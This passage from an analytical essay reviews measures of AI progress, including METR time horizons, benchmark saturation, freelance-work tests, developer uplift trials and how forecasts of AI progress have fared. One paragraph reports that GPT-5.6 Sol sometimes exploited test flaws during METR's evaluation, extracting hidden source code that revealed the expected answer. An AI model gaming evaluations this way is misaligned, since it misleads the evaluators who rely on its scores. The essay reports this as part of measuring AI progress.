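Errors of this kind distort the trend less, because a mistake about the length of a task affects every model that attempts it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who failed, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder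 tasks to stronger testers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and growth would have been faster than the chart shows.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty relates to human time, rather than assuming the shape of the relation. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is an example of Lewis's objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. A period of fast doubling may therefore partly reflect models moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

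Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

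### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A model with a 50% horizon of several hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long, so the figure is of little use to an employer whose work has to be right most of the time. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

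Some of that difference would exist in any system that makes mistakes. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32% of h. For GPT-5 this gives 44 minutes, but the measured figure was a little over half of that.

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, so GPT-5's two horizons determine it (β is about 0.81). The table compares the curve with a constant failure rate.

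| Task length for a person | Success if failure is equally likely every minute | Success on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 97% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 was worse at short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest, and better at long ones. Other models follow the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

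The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this much variation, the average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, because a few short tasks are impossible for the model and a few long ones are easy. Faulty tasks would also lower the success rate on short tasks. Some agents also notice their errors and recover, contrary to the assumption that any error is fatal. In samples of failed runs, 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 consisted of repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1.

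(The exact position of GPT-5's 80% point deserves some caution. At 25 minutes it lies inside the stretch where Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes, so a small change in the success rate could move it a long way.)

Some of GPT-5's failures are random slips, and others occur on tasks that are beyond the model. As with repeated attempts on a benchmark, trying again helps with the slips but not with the tasks it can't do. A user who learns which tasks those are can still rely on the model for the others.

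Much everyday work requires a success rate above 80%. Taken literally, the fitted curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons for success rates this high, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and one broken task could distort the result.

On METR's kind of task, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in Kwa and colleagues' data. If the 50% horizon stays five times as long, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 2.3 doublings after they reach it at 50%. That delay is 16 months at the 2025 rate and a little over eight months at the rate in METR's latest update.

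### Problems that nobody had solved

The most dramatic results of 2026 came from mathematics. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

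OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. This score is more direct evidence about the ability to solve unfamiliar problems than a mathematics score is, because subject knowledge helps little in a game with unknown rules.

Any high score on a published test may reflect contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions or close copies of them in training. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, had lost its value partly because of contamination, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. FrontierMath's problems are better protected, although OpenAI's funding of the benchmark has led to a dispute about access.

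Contamination can't explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

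No text in the training data contained this proof, so it refutes the claim by some sceptics that language models could only recombine what people had already written. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Lean also catches every invalid step, so the model could be wrong very often and still succeed, whereas a surgeon or an accountant has no such checker. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what present systems can do at their best, with expert help, but very weak evidence that they are dependable.

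The wider record makes it unlikely that one famous success was a lucky exception. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Nobody has published a matching count of the problems AI failed to solve, so these results give no success rate.

Saturation is a different problem. When the best models score 98%, the test can no longer separate them or show further progress, and somebody has to build a harder one. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) recently introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scores 12%. We can't conclude much from that score because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, people often build new benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail, so the first scores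 are low almost by design. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to nearly full marks in 14 months.

Even where answers are easy to check, the best model in one field may not be the best in another. Epoch AI computes separate versions of its capability index for mathematics and software. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

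### What an automatic check does for ordinary software

Checkers help with routine work as well as famous conjectures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that complete very large programming jobs when success is easy to test. The agent writes tests, then spends a long time changing its program and keeping the changes that improve the results. This works best when the job divides into small repairs and the agent can easily see what needs fixing.

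Redwood Research tentatively estimated that public models in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks of this kind that need few new ideas. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at about that time. A month is about 167 working hours, so even the low end of Redwood's estimate is about 14 times METR's figure.

The larger figure may overstate what the agent is doing. The version of the post on the forum LessWrong also defines a task's length, when cost is no object, as the time each person would need to work on it if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. Many large, easily checked jobs are short by that definition, because a crowd of newcomers could do them a piece at a time. An agent that rebuilds a huge program against a test suite may never have to keep track of more than a small part of it at once.

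### Work without an answer key

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart and suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading, partly because its tasks, unlike most jobs, come with complete instructions, can be scored by a program, and don't involve other people.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

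That is a very large improvement in 13 months, but Fable 5.2 still falls short on almost six projects in ten, and someone has to check the work to find out which ones. If checking a project takes nearly as long as doing it, a 41% success rate may save no time. It may save a lot of time on something like a logo, which a client can judge at a glance.

The index also separates models that look alike elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 trails Fable 5.2 by only two points on Anthropic's own capability index, but it completed about 21% of the freelance projects, roughly half as many. Either small differences in general capability matter a lot for whole projects, or general indices leave out something that paid work requires. (Differences in effort settings might account for part of it.)

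Other tests of practical work give similar results. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks using ordinary software, GPT-6 Astra succeeds 72.6% of the time and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index.

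Automatic scoring misses some of what employers care about. Human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, mostly because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, according to the same summary that gives Opus 4.6's horizon.

METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. Faisal notes that METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

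### Is the gap between tests and real work growing?

If the gap between capability and reliability were growing, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to everyday work, even if it held for the benchmark tasks. A fixed gap would only delay dependable AI.

Early evidence suggested that models were improving at similar rates on different kinds of tasks, even where their performance differed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time-horizon estimates to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with rougher data. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects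 horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large and growing. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI to estimate that agents had an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes on real tasks at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, for the same models. He also found that the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

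Redwood Research had earlier estimated that time horizons were only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, and it saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly.

Some of this disagreement may come from the 80% threshold. Suppose that 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. On a curve shaped like GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. Naam lists impossible tasks as one objection to his argument. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. His comparison also converts scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, which adds further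 error.

OpenAI's other figures fit this explanation. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If an agent completes nearly half of those tasks but reaches 80% only on tasks as short as 16 minutes, its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Some of its failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length.

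Those failures still matter to an employer, because real work includes missing files and unclear requests, and a good employee would ask about them. If the gap stays at a factor of 40, it equals 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the latest rate. If it tripled between June and November, as Faisal reports from Naam's figures, it can't be converted into months this way. Five months of data from two companies aren't enough to show whether the gap is constant or growing, but another year of the same figures might be.

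### METR's trial with software developers

Users can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

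The result is compatible with the benchmark scores, though it surprised people who had seen them. These developers resembled the maintainers in METR's earlier comparison, who finished tasks many times faster than contractors. A task that counts as long on METR's scale would have taken them little time, and they still had to read and correct the AI's output.

The models in that trial are now far out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up, from which METR concluded that newer models do speed developers up materially. But METR no longer trusts the study's design. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. AI helped less with the tasks that remained, so the measured speedup was probably too small. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the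 time they spent on one task was a poor measure of how much they got done in a day.

In November 2026 METR tried a different method, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, or trains an existing model a little further. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

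Because everyone does the same task, developers can't hold back tasks they want to use AI for. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so the 1.8 figure compares two models and doesn't measure the total benefit of either. The task's result can also be measured with a clock, and models were already strongest at that kind of work.

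## How have earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Over the past two years, most forecasters expected AI's test scores and revenue to rise more slowly than they did. The heads of AI companies tended to overestimate the pace of progress, and several of their short-range predictions did not come true on time. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and jobs so far have been correct. Most forecasts that give a date for AGI have not yet reached that date, so the record is only indirect evidence of their accuracy.

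### Old dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as 1950. Over a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same range of dates as non-experts. The predictions whose dates had not yet passed looked a lot like the ones that had already failed, so there was little reason to trust them more.

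Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and no prediction could yet have been proved too late. The study is good evidence that expertise made little difference to the dates people gave, but it can't show whether today's dates are too early or too late.

Later groups of researchers were more cautious. Hadshar lists three surveys from 2017 to 2019 whose median forecasts for human-level machine intelligence fell between 2060 and 2068, more than 40 years after the surveys. In 2022 and 2023, language models improved much faster than most experts had expected, according to a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which recommended that experts register forecasts for the following two years.

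### The LEAP panel and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute has kept such a register since June 2025 through its expert panel, LEAP, and plans to continue through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. It also includes about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute sends the panel new questions every month and asks for written reasons with each forecast.

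Many questions are settled by a published figure such as a benchmark score. For broader questions, panellists predict how the panel itself will vote later, and these predictions are easy to misread. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, then corrected it after readers objected. An expected share of the vote is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

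*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, including LEAP, with events up to October. Todd is a panellist himself. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
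| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

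Forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had predicted that AI would saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and the top score was within three points of that more than three years early.

GPT-5.2 did better than experts forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, but chance may explain some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the chance that some model would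 do so rises when several companies try.

Todd gives a higher top score, 53%, for the end of 2025. If that set also had 15 problems, the model solved eight. A model with a 14% success rate would solve eight or more about four times in 10,000. Luck is very unlikely to explain that score, so the experts' forecast was clearly too low.

The panel's median forecasts of the time horizon look like an extrapolation of an older, slower trend, which may be how the forecasters went wrong. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, 255 days before the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, as METR first estimated, it would reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If it doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of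 six. Some panellists may have arrived at their forecasts in another way, though.

(Strictly, the May result beat only the public's median of 3 hours. METR's November finding that new models can finish tasks of about a working week suggests that the 80% horizon has since passed all three medians.)

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. On the time horizon question, however, superforecasters did slightly better than experts. Experts tend to forecast more progress than the public, whose median was lower in 71% of comparisons. But when nearly every outcome is above the forecasts, whoever forecasts the highest numbers gets the best score, so we can't tell from these results whether the better forecasters were more skilled or just more optimistic.

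The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant gap, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists and people who work in AI companies, for example, made similar forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament also set their forecasts too low for three older benchmarks, and that individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

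### A survey of people who expected fast progress

A different group came much closer on benchmarks. Early in 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

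| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
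| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, then, the typical forecaster was nearly right twice, too low twice and too high once. (OpenAI's o3 appeared while the survey was open and raised some of the starting values, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some forecasters saw only the old ones.)

They did much worse on revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The three companies' true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents would still have guessed too low with the correct figure, because they expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8-fold.

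Forecasters in the survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and the 30% forecast accounts for most of the error.

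### Mathematics, where most forecasters missed by decades

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median year for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

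Alpöge guided much of the work, so a strict reader might say that AI hasn't yet met the condition alone. LEAP's version of the question asked only whether AI would "substantially assist" with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which allows for human guidance. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, the most optimistic quarter at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less.

If the outcome counts as a yes, the forecasts of 60%, 81% and 30% get Brier scores of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49. These scores understate the error, because they would have been the same if the proof had come in 2039. Someone who gave 60% by 2040 might have given 5% by the end of 2026. Todd forecast a nearer date, giving a 7% chance by December 2027, and his score is 0.86. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

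This shows that the researchers failed to forecast one kind of ability. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of when AI will be able to do surgery or management, where nobody has an automatic way to check results and practice attempts are more expensive.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland has an unusually strong record in forecasting competitions. In the scenario, unreliable agents appear in mid-2025, and a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates much of its coding in 2026. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

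The scenario's authors, at the AI Futures Project, have publicly graded its many numerical predictions. For each quantity they estimate a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly a third.

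| Prediction in the scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion, according to Todd |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leading company in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

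In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. This figure is an average across categories of predictions. Averaging across individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and the group didn't want compute to dominate the result.

One item shows how much a grade can depend on which forecast line the grader uses. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line they originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published line, so 0.66 is the fairer grade.

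By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. But the update also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had been on pace. The first change would tend to raise the estimate and the second to lower it, so their net effect isn't obvious.

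AI 2027 correctly described early 2026 as a period of coding automation. Its authors say their largest error was in forecasting a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. They also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have the level of security that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, had by mid-2026.

A pace of 80% is a good result for such a detailed scenario, and Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. But most of the graded predictions cover the run-up to the claim that made the scenario famous, that automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year. It is too early to check that claim, and accurate predictions about revenue and benchmarks don't test it.

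### Revisions in both directions

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year. That year can be well before the median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's medians. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

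| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later. Lifland's reasons included corrections to their model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. In early 2026 they moved the dates earlier, mainly because METR's newer measurements showed faster growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He cut the 80% time horizon that he assumed full coding automation would require from three years to one.

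Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but Lifland's median moved four years later and then about a year and a half earlier within 12 months. This suggests that the exact year should be given little weight. Since August, the authors have made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival of AGI will no longer count against them if a government slows development.

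### Company leaders and sceptics by one standard

The website AI Forecast Ledger checks whether prominent predictions about AI came true on time. Its page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of its 11 predictions by September, one as a hit and four as misses. The first five rows below use those verdicts. The last three rows cover sceptics' claims, scored in the same way.

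| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI will make radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Hit |
| Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall (2022) | None | Contradicted by later models |
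| Yann LeCun: no language model will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does (2022) | Never | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus: a forecast that AI would solve open mathematics problems is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong by October 2026 |

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code or how to count it, but the ledger's verdict is fair for code in general. In January 2025, Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce that year. Strictly, a claim that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong. If we excuse Altman for that reason, we should also excuse Marcus, whose 2022 essay gave no date and said that deep learning might already be approaching its limits. It seems better to judge both by the impression they gave, which was wrong in both cases.

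Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the mathematics forecast that Marcus dismissed in July 2025. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and describes Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened.

The hit rate of one in five is a poor guide to AI forecasts in general, because the ledger picks the most prominent claims, and people probably notice a claim more when it goes further than the evidence. State of AI Report (2026) grades its own less dramatic predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Neither figure measures calibration, because the forecasts came without probabilities, and a forecaster could score 100% by predicting only things that were nearly certain.

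An outsider has also graded *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

Calling a forecast "missed" doesn't show whether it was off by months or by decades. Todd judges that the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. By contrast, some things that LeCun and Marcus called impossible or fantastical happened within about a year.

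Several leaders' boldest forecasts are still unresolved. Musk gave a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned that forecast into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

### GDP and jobs

Sceptics and most other forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of it would carry on roughly as normal for a while. He finds that most forecasters expected the same, and that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment.

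Their success is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, expected a normal economy in 2026, and so did people who thought AGI was decades away.

It is too early to check the forecasts that would separate these two views. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert instead expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends would give.

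Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models grow more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. Revenue doesn't fit the second half, because it beat the forecasts of nearly everyone, including people who expected AGI very soon. Customers evidently find the models useful enough to pay for, even if the economic effect is too small to see in national statistics.

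### How far Todd's verdict can be trusted

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is mostly right for the questions he scored. But he chose those questions after many of the outcomes were known, and the result favours his general view, since he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Other collections are more mixed. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest forecasters both overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, and the AI Digest forecasters also expected public concern to be three times as common as it was.

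Of his five formal forecasts on the panel, he counts three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He adds that he put too little weight on progress speeding up further. His revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

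### What a good short-range record implies for AGI dates

When a forecaster has correctly predicted the next year's benchmark results several times, there are reasons to trust that person's AGI date only slightly more.

The first problem is the choice of questions. A forecasting panel needs outcomes that someone can settle easily and soon, so it asks about benchmarks with automatic scoring. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a program can grade, so the questions that resolve soonest are concentrated in the areas where AI improves fastest, such as mathematics and code. A panel that underestimates progress there may be about right on nursing or negotiation, but it has few resolved questions on either.

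Errors on different questions also tend to have the same cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose quickly once companies scaled up reinforcement learning. Someone who expected that method to stall would have been too low on all three, and someone who expected it to work would look three times as clever as they were. If every pair of errors among *n* forecasts has correlation ρ, the forecasts carry about as much information as

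*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, which is an invented figure, that is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

Forecasters influence one another too. Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasters across the field moved their expected dates for transformative AI earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then later again in the second half of 2025. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI's help with coding is growing partly defers to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt. In August, he was struck that three methods of predicting automated coding gave nearly the same answer, though he had supplied the estimates for all three. The authors admit that an unconscious bias towards their existing views may have affected their choice of such numbers. Agreement of this kind deserves less weight than agreement between independent forecasters.

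The AI Digest survey provides the most direct evidence on the value of a short-range forecasting record. On the questions that came due, respondents who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they show about AGI. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress towards AGI. Ten more years of accurate benchmark forecasts from either man wouldn't settle that question unless AGI arrived in the meantime.

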